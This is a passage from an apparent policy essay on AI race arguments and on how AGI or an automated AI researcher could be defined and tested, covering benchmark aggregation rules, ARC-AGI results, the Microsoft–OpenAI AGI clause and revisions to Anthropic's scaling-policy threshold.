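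These numbers show that access can spread quickly, but they are weaker evidence of the reorganization that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Horowitz and Kahn cite industry surveys in which 88 percent of companies' AI pilot projects never reached production, often because the AI did not fit the company's systems or the problem. Those surveys date from 2025 or earlier, and better models may have improved the rate. Still, a company can take years to change how it works, even if it can give every employee a chatbot in a week.

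The adoption argument also has a gap, because it concerns benefits to a whole economy and a crash program may have only one customer. The Manhattan Project did not need thousands of companies to adopt the bomb, since one trained bomber group was enough. An AI program for a single agency could avoid much of the wait for adoption, but not all of it. Rosenwasser reports that the US military can take more than a year to certify a vendor and a model.

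### How long does a lead last?

Arbel and Tokson's first argument against an AI race is that it has no finish line. They contrast the space race, which had a clear end when astronauts put a flag on the Moon, with military AI, which they describe as an ongoing accumulation of dangerous capabilities. They say a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation, and they think officials who want that should say so openly.

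This point is persuasive, but it applied equally to nuclear weapons after 1945. Their argument about how fast AI knowledge leaks is more distinctive. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and they redirected their efforts toward it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

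Knowledge also spreads through published papers, openly released models and researchers who change jobs. Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models, through more than 16 million exchanges.

Estimates of the American lead are consistent with this view. In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor put Chinese companies at most six to twelve months behind. About a year later, Rosenwasser put the gap at two to three months. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* judged about equal to the model that was Anthropic's flagship until the month before. These are rough judgments, and the best American models still led on broader measures.

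Some technologies spread more slowly. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, because they rest on factories, capital and manufacturing skills that nobody can download. The atomic bomb spread faster than those technologies but more slowly than AI. After Hiroshima every government knew that a bomb was possible, and Soviet spies had obtained design information from Los Alamos, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and plants. AI also depends partly on physical resources. Arbel and Tokson themselves say that much of the American lead before o1 came from chips, data and money, and they think a durable lead would have to come from chip design, data centers and power generation.

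The evidence about leaks also comes from companies that sell access to their models. Aschenbrenner's project would instead put a few hundred researchers at a secure site. If it never released a model, rivals could not distill it and might not learn which methods had worked. Comparisons of public models may therefore understate a closed project's lead. Arbel and Tokson reply that espionage would give rivals some of this information, and the Manhattan Project's experience supports them. Secrecy might stretch a lead from months to a year or two, but the lead seems unlikely to last indefinitely.

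Even a lead of a few months could matter if the winner could use it. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the Trinity test, so a one-month lead would have been enough. The AI 2027 scenario, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, imagines defense officials asking about cyberwarfare: what if "a six-month AI lead is enough to render an opponent blind and defenseless"? Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, quotes this as an example of hype. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that months are critical, because they think the country that adopts AI better will have the advantage. But their answer assumes there will be no sudden jump in AI capabilities. If one system could disable an opponent's defenses, being slower to adopt AI in factories would be a minor concern.

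In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. The attacker could never rehearse the operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random or disconnect its systems from networks. Even a country with a large lead in AI would still face nuclear retaliation. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that feared its rival was months from a weapon capable of such a strike might attack first, even if the weapon could never have worked. A short lead might therefore have serious consequences without giving the leading country an advantage it could use.

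The critics' argument about leads is weakest on superintelligence. Beall (2025) told a House committee that the United States is in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and one toward superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson's point that customers switch easily between similar AI products applies only to the commercial race. They grant that the strategic advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous", and that a self-improving system might create a durable lead if its gains were exponential, though they doubt this would happen. Their main objection to the superintelligence race is that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably safe. This may be their best reason for staying out of the race, but it doesn't show that the race has no finish line, because a well-defined, reachable goal can still be reckless to pursue.

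### Which arguments depend on weak AI?

Some of the 2025 criticism was based on what AI could not yet do, and part of it is now out of date. Horowitz and Kahn wrote that the most advanced language models still had many of the problems they had in 2022, including shallow reasoning, brittle generalization, and a lack of long-term memory and continual learning. They also took the modest reception of GPT-5 as a sign of normal progress.

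The criticism that AI reasons shallowly no longer holds. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had been unable to answer since the 1930s (Mukunda, 2026, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*). OpenAI says it then used Astra to formalize and verify the proposed proof.

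The complaint that AI generalization is brittle also looks dated. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal itself. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. These results are evidence that a model can learn quickly within a session, but not that it keeps new skills afterward, so the complaints about memory and continual learning are harder to dismiss.

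Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that o3, then OpenAI's newest model, could handle only tasks where errors had minor consequences, and that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, which suggests it can work much more independently. But it scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, so it still fails often, which matters wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

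Their main thesis, however, never depended on models being disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that readers who had moved toward their view because of GPT-5 might have misunderstood that view. However capable a system is, capability is still distinct from power, and military competition still has no natural end. Faster progress in China has strengthened the argument about short leads.

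Critics who argue from slow adoption understate how much the pace of adoption depends on AI's abilities. Of the bottlenecks they list, developing products and training workers are largely cognitive work, so more capable AI could speed up both. Better models would probably help less with reorganizing companies and changing laws, which require people to agree.

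## Can a test be written that shows when AGI has been built?

A government that paid for AGI would need an agreed way to tell whether it had been delivered. In their AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide existing definitions of AGI into those based on its impact on the world, its internal workings or its measured behavior, and they find a fatal flaw in each kind.

OpenAI's 2018 charter gives the best-known definition of AGI by its impact, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor like its focus on AI's effects, but they point out that it describes the state of the world rather than a property of a system, so a laboratory cannot check it when a model is released. The people running a program with this goal might not know for decades whether they had succeeded.

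If AGI is defined by its internal workings, it must understand, reason and learn as people do. Nobody knows how to observe this directly, so researchers test behavior instead. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Current models pass some versions, but Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) observe in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that the test often shows how easy people are to fool. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that requiring humanlike internals is too strict, because AI could transform an economy while still lacking some of a toddler's understanding.

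Most definitions of AGI rely on behavior in controlled settings, usually a score on a benchmark. An examiner can check whether a system meets such a definition, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider these definitions too weak. Once a score becomes the goal, developers can build systems that achieve it without being useful for much else.

Some of these flaws matter less than others to a government program. An agency that wants work done can ignore how a system thinks. It could also test impact on a small scale, by using the system in forty benefits offices for a year and comparing its decisions with those of the staff. That would be an acceptance test for one job, but the agency would learn little about how the system does other jobs. For anything as broad as AGI, measuring behavior is the only practical option, and two research groups have developed this approach in some detail.

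### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google's AI laboratory, compared nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. It should cover both breadth and skill. It should leave out physical tasks but include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. It should require the potential to do a task, not deployment, which avoids the long wait for adoption. It should use tasks that people value. Finally, it should describe stages along a path, not "a single endpoint".

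Their stages start with Emerging AI, which is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Competent AI matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and the next three levels require reaching the 90th percentile, reaching the 99th, and outperforming everyone. "Skilled" adults are those who have the skill being tested, so an examiner would compare a system's English writing only with that of fluent, literate adults. Todd defends this choice in *Do we already have AGI?* by noting that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random.

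A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI because the systems were competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks. They thought many earlier ideas of AGI best matched Competent AGI, a level no public system had reached. According to Todd, a 2025 update left the rating unchanged.

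This is a much better specification than the U.S.-China Commission's definition because it names a comparison group and a percentile. But it doesn't list the tasks, and "most" could mean 51 percent of them or 95 percent. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks. Other researchers dispute how they measure breadth. *Levels of AGI* divides systems into narrow and general, whereas a rival proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), has five degrees of generality.

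In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a successor, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, an examiner would give the AI system and a group of people the same range of tasks under the same conditions, and work out what share of the people the system beat. Burnell and colleagues want the tasks kept private so that developers cannot train on them, and want an independent party to audit the results.

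This comes close to a procedure for an acceptance test, but unlike the 2023 levels, it compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least a high-school education. A system that drafted contracts better than 90 percent of that group could still be worse at it than most lawyers. Google DeepMind's researchers have proposed two human standards in three years, and a system could meet the newer one well before the older one.

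Burnell and colleagues also set no pass mark. The result is a profile of ten percentiles. They would want "further scrutiny" before drawing conclusions even about a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty. The three profiles they published are of hypothetical systems. Several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, still lack good tests, so Burnell and Kelly (2026), in a company blog post of the same name, launched a public competition to create some.

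Tools also make test results harder to interpret. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But if the system can search the internet, a history quiz no longer measures its memory. The examiner can remove the tools and test a system nobody will deploy, or keep them and be unsure which faculty produced the answer.

### A score out of 100

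*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system with at least the range and level of mental skill of a "well-educated adult". It scores systems from 0 to 100 percent, and the pass mark for AGI is 100. The paper has more than thirty authors, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their ten domains, each worth 10 points, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by giving people many different tests and working out which results tended to rise and fall together.

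| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule in a new puzzle | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list held in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
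| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Mentally rotating a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The definition comes with a large collection of tasks and examples but no fixed exam. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. The lack of a fixed exam makes it harder for developers to train for particular questions, but it also lets two graders reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, though a contractor whose payment depended on the total might not.

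The pass mark is stricter than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100 requires mastery of every domain, so a lawyer who had forgotten calculus would fall short. But the test is lenient in leaving out physical skills and specialist job knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score does not directly predict automation or economic effects, so a project could meet this clear specification without knowing what its system was worth. They also list narrower kinds of AI that might arrive before or after AGI, such as one that can run cyberattacks or carry out all of AI research by itself.

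Hendrycks and colleagues published these scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in October 2025 and thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 their project website still showed only those two models, so the far stronger models released since have no official score on the most detailed measure of AGI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, rates this approach highly because it draws on a century of test construction and has a precise reference group. But it distinguishes the psychological theory, which nobody devised with AI in mind, from later choices about how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and certify a result. Hendrycks and colleagues made those choices, and they say other weights could be reasonable.

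### How the scoring rule decides who passes

How a test combines domain scores can matter as much as the scores themselves. Suppose two systems take a test with ten domains and a pass mark of 75. System A scores 95 in eight domains and 20 in the other two, while System B scores 75 in all ten. Both pass if the test averages the scores, since A averages 80 and B averages 75, but only B passes if the test requires 75 in every domain.

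| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the ten scores and divide by ten | 80, passes | 75, passes |
| Geometric mean: multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root | about 70, fails | 75, passes |
| Minimum: take the lowest score | 20, fails | 75, passes |

A is the better system under the arithmetic mean but isn't good enough under the other two rules. The examiner has measured both systems perfectly, but the rules differ in how much great strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. The right amount depends on what the system is for. A drug company with its own chemists might prefer A, because its staff could cover A's two weak domains. An agency that had to leave a system running unattended at a remote station would probably choose B.

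Choosing the weights requires the same kind of judgment. A's two weak domains make up 20 percent of the total when all ten count equally. If an official judged them more important and raised their combined weight above about 27 percent, A would also fail on the arithmetic mean.

The rule would also affect what developers worked on. A's developers would need to raise its two weak scores from 20 to only about 29 to pass on the geometric mean, but to 75 to pass on the minimum, which could take years longer.

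Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, took the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published and averaged them in several ways. GPT-5 scored 58 on the arithmetic mean (a point different from their total), 16 on the geometric mean, and 0 on the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati argues that the stricter means are better because mental abilities depend on one another and the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. He proposes averaging the results over a range of means, from arithmetic to harmonic, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24.

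GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends heavily on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and a single zero makes any geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth. If he had chosen a number a thousand times smaller, GPT-5's score would have fallen by half, to about 8.

He also considers a model identical to GPT-5 except that its memory storage score rises from 0 to 30 out of 100. Using the domain scores in the table above, this change would raise the arithmetic mean by only 3 points, to 60, but would raise the geometric mean to about 54. A minister could therefore see either slow progress or a breakthrough, depending on which mean they followed.

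Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree with Fourati. They warn that their total score "could be misleading", because a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. They also distrust workarounds, such as giving a long transcript to a model that cannot remember last week. They call these "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. But a buyer may not care whether a system remembers a project or rereads the file each morning, as long as the work is good and the rereading is affordable.

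*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates a much stricter approach. A system reaches a level only if it clears a threshold in every family of tests, and its result for each family is its worst result on any test in that family. Strengths therefore can't offset weaknesses, but someone still has to choose the families and thresholds.

### Why capability has no natural unit

Any rule that adds or multiplies scores across domains assumes that the points are comparable. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that they are not, and contrasts AI tests with thermometers. A rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 30 to 40, so temperature has what statisticians call an interval scale, which test scores generally lack. If one student gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics and another gets 4, the first is probably better at it, but it would be absurd to say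 50 percent better.

The importance of a 10-point gain can also range from trivial to enormous, depending on the task and where on the scale the gain falls. Lewis suggests that almost all of an autopilot's value may lie in the last fraction of a percent of reliability, because a system that crashes one flight in a hundred is useless. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative.

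Statistical methods do not remove the problem. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, much as psychologists combine tests into an IQ score. The index assumes a particular curve relating a model's ability to its benchmark scores. Lewis notes that other curves can fit the data just as well and would change the gaps between models. He makes a similar complaint about time horizons, which measure ability by the length of task a model can complete. Progress looks steady on Epoch's index and explosive when measured by time horizons, but Lewis regards the two as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis.

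Lewis accepts that tests can usually rank models. That is enough for an acceptance test of one skill, because the examiner only has to know whether a system is above or below the required level. His argument mainly undermines claims about distance, such as the idea that a model with 57 points is a little over halfway to AGI.

This problem is more damaging to a test of general ability that combines domains. A geometric mean is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the scores, so a rise from 20 to 40 counts as much as a rise from 40 to 80. The disagreement over systems A and B is therefore partly about which scale to use, and Lewis argues that nothing known about intelligence settles that choice. A program could avoid the problem by setting a separate pass mark for each domain, which requires only that scores be ordered within each one, but it would then have to justify ten pass marks.

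Lewis allows that a future theory may do for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature. The bomb's builders already had a comparable theory, which gave them the threshold for a chain reaction. No score on a current AI test marks such a threshold.

### Jagged abilities

The choice of rule matters because AI's abilities are uneven, or "jagged". If AI improved at everything together, a system would pass under every rule at about the same time. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, 2026) describes the pattern as skill at tasks that are very hard for people, combined with mistakes on seemingly simple ones.

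Three results from November 2026 show how widely AI performance varies by task. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. He had found the proof of this 1859 conjecture about prime numbers with the company's AI, Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, the best score was 8 percent when Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in early 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a score of 74.2 percent with tools. But language models were less reliable at controlling a simulated humanoid robot in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2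 Astra, succeeded in only 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks.

These results come from different systems, so they do not form the profile of any one model, but they show how much an assessment depends on the chosen definition. The robot result would not affect a score from Hendrycks and colleagues, who leave out motor skills, but it might affect one from Burnell and colleagues, who list control of a body or robot under generation. The Riemann proof would not raise the Hendrycks score either, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025 and the scale does not measure achievements beyond that level.

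A single model can be just as uneven. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores on three generations of a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, all made by the same nonprofit. Inkling 2 Small, a model the company Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 96.5 percent on the first generation, 81.7 percent on the second and 2.55 percent on the third. Someone who had seen only the first two scores would have badly overestimated the model's ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

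Unevenness also makes it harder for an examiner to sample an AI's abilities. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI's weaknesses as local and opaque, because a small change in wording or format can turn success into failure. It cites a field experiment in which management consultants did better with AI on some realistic tasks and worse on others that looked similar. Mineault adds that abilities missing from AI training data also tend to be missing from the benchmarks developers use. If so, developers and examiners may overlook the same weaknesses.

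AGI can still be defined even though systems' abilities are uneven, as people's are. For example, "at least 75 in every domain" is a clear condition. But the more uneven the progress, the longer the gap between when a system meets a lenient rule and when it meets a strict one. The atomic bomb had no such gap, because the Trinity test would have met any sensible rule for success.

### When models outgrow the test

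ARC-AGI-3, the third of those tests, consists of 135 short puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind it, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It tested the games on about 500 members of the public and kept only the ones people could solve.

In the spring of 2026, no leading commercial model reached 1 percent. Lukas Donkers, a game developer on the project, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that he did not expect a big laboratory to solve the benchmark with money and computing power, and thought it would take a completely new kind of system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and its successor scored 7.78 percent in July. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent two weeks later. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored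 99.9 percent.

Astra's lower score of 62.7 percent came from ARC Prize's standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize treats both results as valid answers to different questions, although it believes that a future AGI should succeed in the standard setup. With a pass mark of 75, Astra would have failed in the standard setup and passed in the other. An official acceptance test would have to settle such details beforehand, but nobody would have thought of some of them yet.

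ARC Prize did not conclude that Astra was AGI. Its staff had already said in the spring that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Gregory Kamradt, its president, claimed only that AGI had not arrived as long as people could solve these problems and AI could not. The benchmark could therefore rule out AGI but never confirm it, whereas a crash program would need a test that could show AGI had been built.

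Many tests that rule AGI out might be combined to show that it has been built. If a system passed every test on which people still beat AI, and researchers tried hard for several years to devise another and failed, the case that it was AGI would be very strong. Kamradt expects something like this to happen eventually. But researchers would reach that conclusion years after the system was built, and by then its developers would have moved on to something better. ARC Prize is already considering how its next tests could cover open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself.

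### AGI in a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft had strong financial reasons to find a workable test. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, the agreement gave it rights to OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. The clause was meant to prevent a single investor from controlling AGI, but it also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

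The companies also reportedly adopted a financial definition, under which AGI was an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants could check whether a system met this definition, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone have earned billions without being generally intelligent. The definition would also miss a highly intelligent system that its owner kept in a laboratory or gave away. Definitions by impact, like this one, can be easy to check because they measure something other than intelligence.

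In October 2025 the companies tried a third approach, agreeing that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement gave no criteria for the panel to apply. Relying on a panel's judgment is defensible, since courts often have judges decide whether a person acted "reasonably" when no statute could list every case, but it requires both sides to trust the panel more than the definition. The new agreement also made the verdict less important, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 whatever the panel decided.

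The two companies dropped the AGI clause in April 2026, before anyone had used it. They were well advised and had billions of dollars at stake, and they had tried a board's judgment, a profit figure and an expert panel before choosing terms that did not depend on AGI. This does not prove that a workable test was impossible, since businesses have many reasons to simplify a contract. But an official drafting a contract for a federal AGI program would start from much the same choices.

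Defense law has so far not required an exact definition of AGI. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes studying technologies that could lead to AGI. The committee can work with only a rough idea of what AGI is because its findings do not trigger a payment or end a program, but a procurement law would need a more exact definition.

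### Declaring AGI

Without an agreed test, people have repeatedly declared on their own authority that AGI has been achieved. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth was not enough if the models were often wrong. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said he knew AGI when he saw it and had now seen it, while the business professor Ethan Mollick called o3 a "jagged AGI". Jensen Huang of Nvidia was telling people in the spring of 2026 that AGI had been achieved, and he said so again months later, after the launch of Astra.

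The consultancy Forrester took more care. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, its analysts apply criteria they wrote down in August 2025, which describe software that can pursue goals on its own across domains, learn new skills and collaborate. The analysts accuse Marcus, among others, of moving the goalposts toward superintelligence. They say he helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look well beyond human level.

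Forrester's complaint is reasonable, since any acceptance test requires writing the criteria first. But Forrester's conclusion still depends on which written definition one picks. "Learning new skills" could mean working out an unfamiliar game within an hour, which Astra can do, or remembering something a month after learning it, for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason the declarations keep coming. It treats human-level AI as one point on a continuum and suggests that society may go through a series of transformations instead of a single step. If this is right, each large advance will look like the arrival of AGI to somebody, and the next one will make that judgment seem premature. Developers kept working after September's declarations, and by November 17, ARC Prize's results included two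 newer generations of OpenAI's models, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

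## Could an automated AI researcher be the finish line?

Testing for AGI is hard largely because AGI is so broad. Some advocates therefore prefer a narrower target, an automated AI researcher, meaning an AI system that can do a human AI researcher's work, including choosing what to work on. Testing for one would not require listing every cognitive task or deciding how much calculus a lawyer should remember. AI research is one occupation, and researchers do almost all of their work on computers. They read papers, think of ideas, write code to test them, run the experiments and interpret the results. AI companies employ such researchers and can therefore try a new model on real research as soon as it is ready.

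The main argument for this target is in *Situational Awareness*, where Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that developers need to automate only AI research, because automated researchers could then work out how to automate everything else. A system that could not run a hospital or control a robot would still be enough if it could help build one that could. If he is right, a government could define its goal as automating one job, rather than the U.S.-China Commission's "every task". Whether AI progress would then sustain itself is a separate question.

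An AI researcher's job combines execution, such as writing code and running experiments, with judgment, such as choosing a question, spotting a promising result and knowing when to give up. AI has advanced much further at execution than at judgment, and it may master the two at very different times.

### OpenAI's intern

OpenAI has come closest to publishing a delivery schedule. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set target dates of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. On September 6, 2026, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal on time.

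OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. This is much narrower than any definition of AGI, but it sets no required success rate, and "under human direction" could mean one instruction at the start or a correction every twenty minutes.

The most widely quoted figure in the announcement was that, by mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, for example by writing and running code. Jungco (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that the figure measures running time. Agents ran for a combined 24.8 hours for every eight hours that people worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the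 figure as more than three days of research output for each human day, but running time includes failed attempts. If a researcher set four agents to work on the same bug for six hours and three of them failed, their running time would still count as three agent-workdays.

Some of OpenAI's other figures also measure activity. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown significantly.

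The success rate on real tasks is more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and found that success generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. However, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition allows any amount of direction, so these interventions do not contradict it. But they show that agents often needed help even with tasks that fit into one working day, and the definition includes tasks of several days.

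OpenAI also sorted its agents' work into six phases of research: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of what they wrote. Word counts are a poor measure of planning, since a research director's most valuable contribution in a month may be one sentence. But OpenAI also said that people still choose its research priorities, pick which ideas to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release systems.

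As Gear Live (2026) pointed out, OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The company did disclose many of the weaknesses in its evidence and called its measurements preliminary. It also committed to a date eleven months ahead, which most people who declare AGI have not done. But a government buying an automated researcher would need someone independent of the seller to test it.

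The goal for March 2028 is vaguer. OpenAI describes an automated AI researcher that can work "under human supervision" to advance AI and its safety. Kahn describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Neither description specifies how much supervision the system could need and still meet the goal.

This is difficult to settle because OpenAI may choose to keep people involved. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the main challenge is to automate research in a way that keeps people part of the process. If OpenAI's staff still approve every large experiment in 2028, an outsider could not tell whether the AI was unable to choose experiments or the company had decided not to let it. An examiner would have to test the system without those approvals, which a careful company might refuse to allow.

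### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has tried to define a similar point for a different purpose, managing catastrophic risks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company has said it will take certain steps to manage those risks. One threshold concerns automated AI research, and Anthropic has rewritten it several times, according to the change log in Anthropic (2026) and later accounts.

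| In force from | What would count as crossing it |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A lower threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research work, and a higher one for causing dramatic acceleration in AI development |
| February 2026 | A single threshold: AI that can "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| April 2026 | The same, with "progress" clarified to mean the abilities of AI systems overall |
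| July 2026 | Progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research |

The April change, in version 3.1, clarified an ambiguity that readers had noticed. "Doubling the rate of progress" could mean that AI systems improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic said it meant the first and that the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the two readings set very different standards.

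*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows why finding better methods twice as fast would not double the pace of AI progress. AI systems improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that use it better. If each source usually provides half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, researchers have to find better methods three times as fast to double the total, since (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.

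Finding better methods also takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so if computing power is fixed, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labor. To triple that pace, researchers would have to work nine times as fast. If they became twice as productive, they would make discoveries about 1.4 times as fast, and AI would improve only about 1.2 times as fast. An official who misread the February wording could therefore have declared the threshold crossed at less than a quarter of the required gain in labor.

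The larger change came in February, when Anthropic changed its threshold from doing an entry-level researcher's job to doubling the rate of progress. A contractor could, at least in principle, deliver a system that does the job. Nobody can deliver a doubled rate of progress in the same way, because it also depends on the buyer's computing power, staff and remaining good ideas. The same system might double progress at one company and barely change it at another. Anthropic had a reasonable motive, since faster progress is what makes the capability dangerous. But the new threshold, like OpenAI's charter definition of AGI, mostly describes a system's effects.

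The old version had also become hard to apply. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out the lower threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also dropped its commitment to produce an "affirmative case" once a model crossed the threshold. This was to be a detailed argument that the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

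Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's view that its old policy had given it a perverse incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could require expensive precautions or even a pause. A company with a public deadline to meet, such as OpenAI, has an incentive to declare that it has crossed one. If a federal program paid on delivery and imposed strict controls at the same point, its contractor would have both incentives.

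### What outside reviewers found

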